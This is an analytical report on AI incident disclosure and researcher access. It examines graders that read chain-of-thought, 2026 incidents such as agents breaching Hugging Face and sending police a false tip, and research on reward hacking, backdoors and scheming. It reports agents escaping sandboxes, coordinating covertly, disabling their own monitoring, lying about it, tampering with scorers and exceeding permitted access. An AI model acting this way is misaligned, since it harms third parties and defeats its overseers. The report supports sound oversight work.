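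Even if some admissions disappeared, Redwood expects the models would usually still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out. The greater loss would be early evidence that a model had bad goals. Newer models could also learn to omit such admissions, because both companies train them partly on the output of older ones. Redwood thinks this reuse of output, and the effects of grading the models' visible answers, may well do more to make reasoning unreliable than the accidental grading did. An investigator would therefore need to know which earlier models had supplied training text, as well as which graders had read the reasoning.

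### A hundred samples

Anthropic already examined its tasks before training for ways to cheat and for mismatches between instructions and rewards, and it monitored the model's behavior during training. These checks found many faults, but reward code that reads a field it shouldn't looks normal unless someone checks which fields it reads.

Redwood Research proposed a simple audit: take 100 random training episodes and read exactly what the reward code received in each. If 8% of episodes have the error, the chance that none of the 100 contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The detection formula used earlier for rare faults gives the following results for the three errors:

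| Error | Share of episodes | Chance of catching it with 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | At most 1% | About 30,000 or more |

The audit works only if the person reading the samples knows that reward code should not see the reasoning, and Redwood suspects that poor communication about this was part of the problem. Even an auditor who overlooked half of the exposed episodes would have a 98% chance of catching the error in Mythos.

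For very small errors, it makes more sense to choose where to look. Redwood suggests concentrating on the parts of training that influence a model most, such as the end, where most of Opus 4.6's smaller error occurred. If all the exposed episodes fell within a final stage and made up 1% of it, a random sample of 100 episodes from that stage would have a 63% chance of including at least one. An auditor could also take a few samples from every kind of task, since this sort of error usually comes from how a team built a particular task.

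Redwood also describes an automatic check in which a program changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and scores the episode again. If the score changes more than it normally does between repeats, the grader is probably using the reasoning. This check can cover far more episodes than a person can read, but it might miss a grader that receives the reasoning but is rarely affected by it. Checking which inputs the grading code receives would find that case too, if the company has kept the records.

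Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours of work, and that one person would have needed a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training. These are rough guesses, since Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. Even if building the process had taken ten times as long, it would have been a small expense for a company training frontier models.

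### What a comparison could have added

These errors were common enough that neither company needed a larger archive to find them. They affected 8% and 1.5% of episodes, so either company could have found its own with a few hundred samples. A comparison between companies would instead have helped by giving each one a reason to look.

Anthropic supplied such a reason in February, when it reported the smaller error. A body that collected reports from every developer could have asked them all that week to read 100 inputs to their reward code and report what they found. Anthropic would almost certainly have found the larger error two months before it disclosed it. OpenAI would have had a good chance of finding its own error if the affected training had already taken place. A single project could have made the check compulsory, which is a real advantage over a public document that rivals may ignore.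 But a regulator could have done the same, and neither would have needed to move training data between companies.

The wording of the request would have mattered, because if the body had only asked how often a grader had seen the reasoning, Anthropic might honestly have answered with the figure it knew, under 0.01%. The federated query about graders has the same weakness if companies answer it from a list of known errors, so they would have to run it on the raw inputs to the reward code.

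Anthropic's experience is also a warning for supporters of a single project. It had the records, the legal right to open them and staff who understood the problem, and it had just found one error of this kind. It did not need access to another company's data. Redwood guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A merged project would have even more groups and would need to make one team responsible for those checks, which Anthropic could have done without a merger.

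Sharing task code could also spread one mistake to every model. The error at Anthropic affected three models. OpenAI trained its models separately and still made a similar mistake, which is more reason to think that the mistake is easy to make and that other developers should check for it. Two companies are too few to show how common it is.

The outside reviewers at Redwood know this subject well, but in April they had to judge OpenAI by what they had heard about its staff and what its models wrote, and neither revealed the error. They were more useful once the companies had disclosed some information. They then proposed an audit that any developer could copy, and OpenAI edited its post to answer their most important questions.

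For other developers, outsiders may not even know the official policy. Redwood Research's home page, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, lists a post titled "We don't understand whether GDM intentionally trains on CoT", prompted by Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4. Until Google DeepMind makes its policy clear, an outsider who learned that one of its graders had read a model's reasoning could not tell whether this was accidental or intentional.

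## What developers disclosed in 2026, when, and who found it

The grading errors affected only the companies' own models. In many of the other failures that came to light in 2026, AI agents acted on other people's websites and servers, and the people affected often didn't hear about it for weeks or months. A company may be silent because nobody noticed the event, nobody thought it reportable, the facts were still unclear, or the company held the report back for legal or commercial reasons. Supporters of a single project could cite the delays as evidence that competing developers withhold their failures, but withholding is only one possible cause, and a merger would not help equally with all of them.

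### The main cases

| Case | When it happened | When someone noticed | When the public heard | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July, after warning signs from May | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations during tests | Before 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
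| Claude and GPT models act against real targets in British government tests | July | By 4 August | 4 August | AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts | Before September | OpenAI, reportedly weeks before the public | 4 September | Outside researchers, independently of OpenAI |
| A fourth Claude break-in | January | August | After 31 August | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September | Unclear |
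| Claude agents file 20 US visa applications | May and August | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Claude sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Anthropic |

The table can't include failures that are still secret, so it can't be used to estimate how much companies hide. It is better evidence of who finds failures. No rival developer is among the known finders, which weakens the argument that rivals search hardest for each other's faults.

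Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute come closest to the comparison that supporters of a single project want. The American broadcaster KRDO reports that the institute ran 122 hacking challenges and found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs, most of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 such actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One tester therefore found the same kind of failure in two rivals' models without owning either company.

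### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes what the company's staff saw before the breach. In May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during training began leaving each other notes on an internal server, which became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the unauthorized internet access.

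On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of hacking skills and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI removed the agents' access, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Agents rebuilt it on 8 July and got into Hugging Face's systems three days later.

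A Washington Post article listed in the AI Incident Database begins by saying that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks. According to OpenAI, some staff noticed early signs, but the people who could have acted on them either did not hear about them or did not see the danger. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the breach. OpenAI was already monitoring the chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

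Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach while it was happening. The people who noticed its precursors did not think them serious enough to stop the work. Both failures occurred inside one company that owned all the relevant records.

OpenAI needed another company's records to connect its agents to the breach. After Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Then an alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to some stolen Hugging Face credentials. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, they found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. With this small exchange of records, they connected the agents to the breach within a day. A merger of frontier developers would not have helped, because Hugging Face would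 have remained outside it.

OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, but by then Hugging Face knew about the connection and OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary of the same name, that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

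Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, but they worried that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the program worked so they could trick it. OpenAI later explained that its version of the program didn't make that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

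OpenAI's terms excluded most of what might explain its slow response. The investigators did not study the earlier message boards, the strength of the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so they could not check OpenAI's account of why the warnings in May and June had no effect. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

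Readers on the forum LessWrong criticised these limits in the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One objected that the investigators could not ask whether the misbehaviour belonged to a broader pattern, the question a shared archive is supposed to answer. The investigators also could not use the main model, which OpenAI had closed to its own researchers too. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

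Anthropic has since agreed to a wider METR investigation of its own incidents. It says METR will have an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees who are allowed to share confidential information. The difference between the two agreements suggests that OpenAI's restrictions were partly a choice, and that outside investigators can get more access to a company without a merger.

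### What OpenAI knew about the wiki and Medicare

On 4 September the Nightingale Collective, a group of outside researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, an old website for German software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before roughly 17,000 posts appeared (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The researchers used the site's edit history to reconstruct deleted pages. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks (cited in The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

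This is the clearest case of a company knowing about a failure and not reporting it. OpenAI said this was because the industry lacked standards for disclosing such incidents, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes it as saying it was "past time" to define some. That is plausible, because posts on a nearly abandoned wiki are neither a typical security breach nor a serious injury. But OpenAI also had an obvious reason to avoid more bad publicity so soon after the Hugging Face incident, and the public evidence fits either explanation.

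ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says agents left data for other agents on a school teacher's chemistry website and the personal pages of Polish technology workers, as well as on the wiki. Someone who knew about only one of these sites might have dismissed the data there as spam.

The delay in the Australian case is harder to judge. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal in June but that the government did not hear about it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and outside experts began searching logs from earlier in the year, according to Reuters reporting carried by CTech. That search may have turned up the Medicare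 breach, in which case OpenAI did not know about it for much of the delay. Without knowing when OpenAI's staff first noticed the breach, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was a decision to wait.

### What Anthropic found in its own logs

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests. It had found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the organisations had not detected anything, so Anthropic might have kept those cases secret for a long time. That it published them is evidence that rivals don't always hide their failures, though OpenAI's admission may have made the decision easier because Anthropic was no longer the first to disclose one.

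In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

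Evidence of the January break-in had been in Anthropic's archive for about seven months. Anthropic's staff looked more carefully at their records because they were preparing for an outside investigation, and they did not need a rival's data to find the break-in.

Other developers could still learn from these cases. The same outside partner built all four tests and, because of a configuration error, left them connected to the internet. If the partner also supplied other companies, they would have known from a quick warning which of their runs to check. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosures, since one of its new tests imitates part of the Hugging Face attack.

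Anthropic's early report gave other developers a useful warning, but its explanation of the incidents was misleading. In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After more experiments, it concluded that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic now regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed, and explains that it limited its first analysis to disclose the incidents promptly.

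On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed several more unintended actions. In one test, it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages. One page was about a real unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and Claude sent the police a made-up witness account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic's instructions forbade destructive submissions but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

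According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), on 28 September Anthropic found in its test logs a tip that Claude had sent 72 days earlier. Anthropic told the public 11 days after finding it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came from Anthropic not reading the logs, rather than from keeping a known problem quiet.

Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff missed the forms or saw them and thought them trivial. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts does not settle this, because the company reported only whether it had found anything as serious as the four break-ins. The White House has since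 demanded immediate disclosure of such behaviour, and Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal tests until it is confident in its monitors.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case, in which a setting removed some safety filters for about 50,000 contractors and also turned off logging of the messages those filters would have flagged, so Anthropic later had to search the raw conversations. A shared archive of flagged messages would have contained nothing from these contractors, and an analyst might have taken that as a sign of safety.

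### What the companies publish now

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review by OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which usually involve complex cases and third parties, take longer. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

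OpenAI says it will favour openness even when unsure whether an incident matters, and that it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends. This should help with cases like the wiki, where staff knew what had happened but had no rule about reporting it. It won't help with failures nobody notices. The short deadlines also wouldn't apply to most of the cases outsiders care about, since Hugging Face, Medicare and the wiki all involved third parties. OpenAI can delay details for legal or security reasons, and its own staff decide how much investigation each case needs.

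With the framework, OpenAI published its first six cases:

- an unreleased model added instructions to its own notes, including some to ignore messages from developers;
- models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol;
- a model looked for other people's access credentials online, then made up company earnings when it could not get the real figures;
- models twice put task material on public websites without asking the user;
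- agents in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through an internal server;
- agents put a workbook on public websites to share it, although their instructions limited them to local files.

The earliest of these events happened in October 2025, but OpenAI says it had observed all six in the previous six months. If both statements are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice the October case.

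By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). On 20 October, it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. A company can therefore publish a failure while the facts are unclear, as long as it says they are unclear.

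OpenAI had also voluntarily disclosed some failures before it had a framework. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, reported that a model built for very long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

Anthropic has relied more on system cards, which it publishes with new models. These often give the rate of a behaviour in a particular test, which a list of striking cases can't provide. But they come out too rarely to serve as warnings. Anthropic now promises regular reports between system cards, with criteria for what it will include and when.

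Every case in the table concerns OpenAI or Anthropic, but other companies' models probably misbehave too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, states that models from Meta, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, hacked other organisations.

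Google DeepMind publishes safety reports with its models, but the one for Gemini 4 left Redwood unsure about a basic training policy. xAI explained Grok's remarks about South Africa after users had seen them. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish technical papers and the weights of many models. Outsiders can test those models, but neither the papers nor the weights record what agents did inside the companies.

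This uneven disclosure makes the two most open companies look the most dangerous. It also gives the others a reason to stay quiet, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures drew criticism from governments and police. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably see the lawsuit as a reason not to disclose incidents.

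### Tens of thousands of episodes

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Unnamed sources told her that these included models escaping sandboxes, setting up message boards and trying to avoid monitors, and that the total could grow considerably. Many of the incidents had not become public.

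The number covers very different events, so it is weaker evidence of large-scale concealment than it sounds. Some events came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The count includes both failed and successful attempts, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. For instance, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs, but it could not complete those tasks without escaping.

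Mills's sources put each company's test runs at hundreds of thousands or more, which is too vague to give a rate. If 20,000 incidents came from 500,000 runs, the rate would be 4%, but if they came from 50 million, it would be 0.04%. The count also depends heavily on the definition of an incident. Anthropic could have reported either 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access or four serious incidents from its scan of a single archive.

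Even so, the companies knew about far more misbehaviour than they had published. They could have published counts of the minor episodes and noted which tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour.

### Which silences a merger would end

The best-documented delays occurred because developers didn't notice the incidents, and a merger would do little to prevent that. OpenAI had a monitor that could have caught the Hugging Face attack but had not applied it to the relevant tests. Anthropic already had the transcripts of the January break-in and the false police tip. A single project could require every team to use the same monitor, and it could have ordered a search of every archive on the day of the first disclosure in July. Anthropic published the results of its first search just nine days after that disclosure, so the gain there would have been small, but it could have been much larger at companies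 that never searched.

A single project would also need fewer formal reports, because its safety staff could read other teams' files without waiting for someone to decide that an event was reportable. Warnings could still fail to get from one team to another, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

Merging would remove a company's fear of helping its competitors, but it isn't clear that this fear caused any of the delays in the table. The public and the Australian government were the main parties left uninformed about the wiki and the Medicare breach. A single project would have the same reasons to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and if a government owned it, officials might also classify the records. Sharing failures internally would be easier, but the project might tell outsiders less.

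Merging the companies' records would help most where the facts are unclear. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face model, and that training had rewarded those attempts. Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Claude's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The behaviour did not become more common during training. Someone with both companies' records could investigate whether different training choices led to similar break-ins. That could improve the explanations, but neither company needed the other's training records to report what its agents had done.

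## Model access and computing power for safety researchers

To learn whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's training choices led to similar break-ins, a researcher would need to run both companies' models and perhaps retrain them. Most safety researchers outside the companies can only send questions to finished models and have a tiny fraction of the companies' compute. A merger might remove both limits for the researchers it employed, but it could make things worse for everyone else.

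### What each level of access makes findable

Companies can give researchers different levels of access to a model. The levels below are listed roughly from most to least common, though a company can grant one without granting those above it.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A failure that becomes findable |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Send prompts and read the answers | Cheating that shows in what the model does |
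| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to write each word | Harmful answers too rare to turn up in samples |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | Bad behaviour that a little extra training brings out |
| Full chains of thought | Read the reasoning itself, not a summary | Good behaviour that depends on the model noticing a test |
| Weights | Measure and alter the model's internal activity | The same dependence when the model doesn't mention the test |
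| Saved training versions | Run the model as it was at earlier stages | The point in training at which a fault appeared |
| Training data | Search the data, or change it and retrain | Faults that come from particular documents |

Safety researchers can do a good deal of work just by prompting a model. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, the model used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, and a model that used the program 45% of the time would still avoid it in all five about one time in 20. But the change suggests that the first experiment partly measured how the model responded to an ambiguous instruction, and Hoang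 needed no special help from OpenAI to discover this.

Reward hacking is a kind of cheating in which a model passes a task's checks while violating the task's intent. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted detectable shortcuts in a set of coding tasks so that software could catch a cheating model without a human or AI judge. This made it possible to compare frontier models and to test whether a warning in the prompt also prevents tricks that the warning doesn't mention.

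Access to a model's output probabilities helps researchers estimate how often rare failures will occur. Suppose a harmful reply consists of ten words, and the model gives each a probability of one in four, given the words before it. The chance of the whole reply is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. A researcher who could only ask questions would need about 3.1 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it, but one who could see the probabilities could calculate its chance from a single pass through the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how often models would misbehave across up to a thousand times more queries than the team had tested. The calculation covers only the wordings a researcher thinks to check, so it works better for known dangers than for unexpected ones.

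Fine-tuning access can let researchers find failures that they could not find by questioning the original model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious or power-seeking answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class.

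Access to full chains of thought matters because developers usually show customers only a summary, or nothing. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid secretly breaking rules, and the rate of secret rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. In its reasoning, the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. Further experiments found that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement, so someone who saw only the answers would have mistaken the whole drop for progress.

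Cheating is hard to find even with complete transcripts. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta assembled 169 runs by AI research agents, 41 with real cheating and 128 with cheating that the researchers inserted. A typical run was over a million characters long and contained one cheating command among hundreds of ordinary ones. The best AI judge, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 at locating the cheating commands. A judge would get about that score if it found 65% of them and 65% of the commands it flagged were actually cheating. Most of the other judges scored below 53.

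Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine and change its internal activity as well as read its output. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that researchers found internal activity associated with recognising a test and suppressed it, after which the model misbehaved more in some cases. A tester without the weights could have suspected that the model behaved better because it recognised the test, but could not have suppressed that activity to check.

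Researchers can use checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, to find out when its behaviour changed. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the insecure-code effect in small open models and examined checkpoints from their own fine-tuning. The bad behaviour appeared abruptly at one stage of training, along with a change inside the model. They could not have learned from the finished model alone whether the change was sudden or gradual.

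Researchers who control the training data can test directly whether it causes a failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes from scratch on text that included planted documents. They reported in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase, even in a model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest model. The result contradicted the common assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data.

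In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for this hidden aim without being told what it was. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the fourth team had neither. Luck and skill could also have played a part, since only one team had the lowest level of access.

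### What open models can replace

Researchers without special permission can use open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and fine-tune. Several of the experiments above used them, or could have. But open-weight developers rarely release their training data or reward code. Fully open models, such as the Olmo family from the non-profit Ai2, come with data, training code and checkpoints. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool lets anyone match passages in a model's answer to identical text among trillions of words of training data within seconds. Only employees of the developers can do this for Claude or GPT.

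The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and fully open models are further behind. Companies also replace models quickly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, lists four new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the week from 12 to 18 November 2026. A six-month study of an open model will therefore describe a system well behind the ones companies are using by the time it is finished.

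Some failures appear only when a model is capable enough to carry them out. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI used a simulated hacking exercise to test whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to touch. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked such targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target relies on. AISI ran the tests with the filters that normally block such activity switched off, which the public can't do. If researchers had waited for an equally capable open model, they would have learned of the problem after customers started using Astra.

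Tests on open models can also lead researchers to overestimate faults in closed ones. In Gray Swan's tests of cheating, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A researcher who measured cheating only in those models would overestimate it in the leading closed ones. Open models are therefore better for studying how a kind of fault arises than for estimating how often it occurs in a particular company's model.

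### The compute gap

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute the previous year, mostly on experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Anthropic's later commitments are far larger, though they also cover serving customers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list by the critic Nathan Calvin that includes $500 billion of compute deals by Anthropic and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that these were ordinary business. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*).

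In a 2024 survey for *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues found that academics typically had between one and eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train models, for days or weeks at a time. Stanford's Marlowe cluster, which opened to researchers across the university, has 248 high-end GPUs. Britain's Isambard-AI, launched in 2025 as the country's most powerful public computer, has 5,448 and serves many scientific fields. That is under 3% of the roughly 200,000 that the company xAI had in its Colossus cluster that year.

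Public programmes and company schemes narrow the gap only slightly:

| Source of compute or funding | Amount | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | About $5 billion in one year | OpenAI |
| US National AI Research Resource, as its task force proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year | Researchers in all fields |
| AISI's Alignment Project, by early 2026 | About £27 million, or $36 million, in total | Alignment researchers in several countries |
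| Anthropic's fellowship | About $15,000 of compute a month | Each fellow |
| OpenAI's researcher access programme | Up to $1,000 of credits | Each successful applicant |

The American resource has run as a pilot since January 2024 and relies on federal agencies and contributions from companies. AISI's project started in 2025 with £15 million and offers grants of up to £1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic support it, so some of the money for independent research comes from companies whose models that research may criticise.

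How much compute funding helps depends on the research question. If an agent's run costs $1, a $1,000 credit buys 1,000 runs, and if none of them fails, the rule of three excludes failure rates above about 0.3%. With a $1 million grant, the same result would exclude rates above about 1 in 333,000. Simple audits, such as Redwood's proposal to read 100 training episodes, are cheaper still. Retraining is much harder for outsiders. Suppose the analyst who traced the false test reports needed ten retraining runs at $500,000 each, five with the original reward code and five with the corrected version. They would cost $5 million, almost four times AISI's largest grant, and she would still need permission to use the checkpoint and the reward code. Without it, she would have to run the experiment on a different model.

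### What outsiders found with different access

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, shows how much outsiders can learn without inside access. Its cheating test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, achieves the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

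| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Twenty-five scenarios are too few to separate the two OpenAI models, but enough to show that Grok 4.7 and Astra behave very differently. Google DeepMind's own models differ from each other nearly as much as models from different companies do. Either comparison could give the analyst a case without the fault, which helps to isolate its cause. Gray Swan compared rival companies' models without a merger, and it keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

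The tracker can't explain the differences, because that would require reward code and training histories. It also can't show that Astra's low score carries over to other tasks. An earlier version, the same company's GPT-6 Astra, had used the chess program in all of Hoang's first 20 games. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests, and notes that cheating can also make a model look more able than it is. A tester who doesn't read the transcripts may count an answer the model got by cheating as evidence of skill.

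In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 matched or outperformed Claude Opus 4 on many of its measures. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, whereas its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Each company found a weakness that the other's usual tests might have understated. The tests covered only the models' behaviour, and neither company shared its training records.

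METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. All four companies took part voluntarily. METR had to negotiate what it could publish, but it reports that none of the companies removed information important to its conclusions, except where noted. One outside body can therefore assess four rivals in the same month and protect their secrets, at least on terms that all four accept.

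### What withheld material changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer a rare chance to see how private information affects a judgement. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 as well as the public version, and found the evidence in it generally clear.

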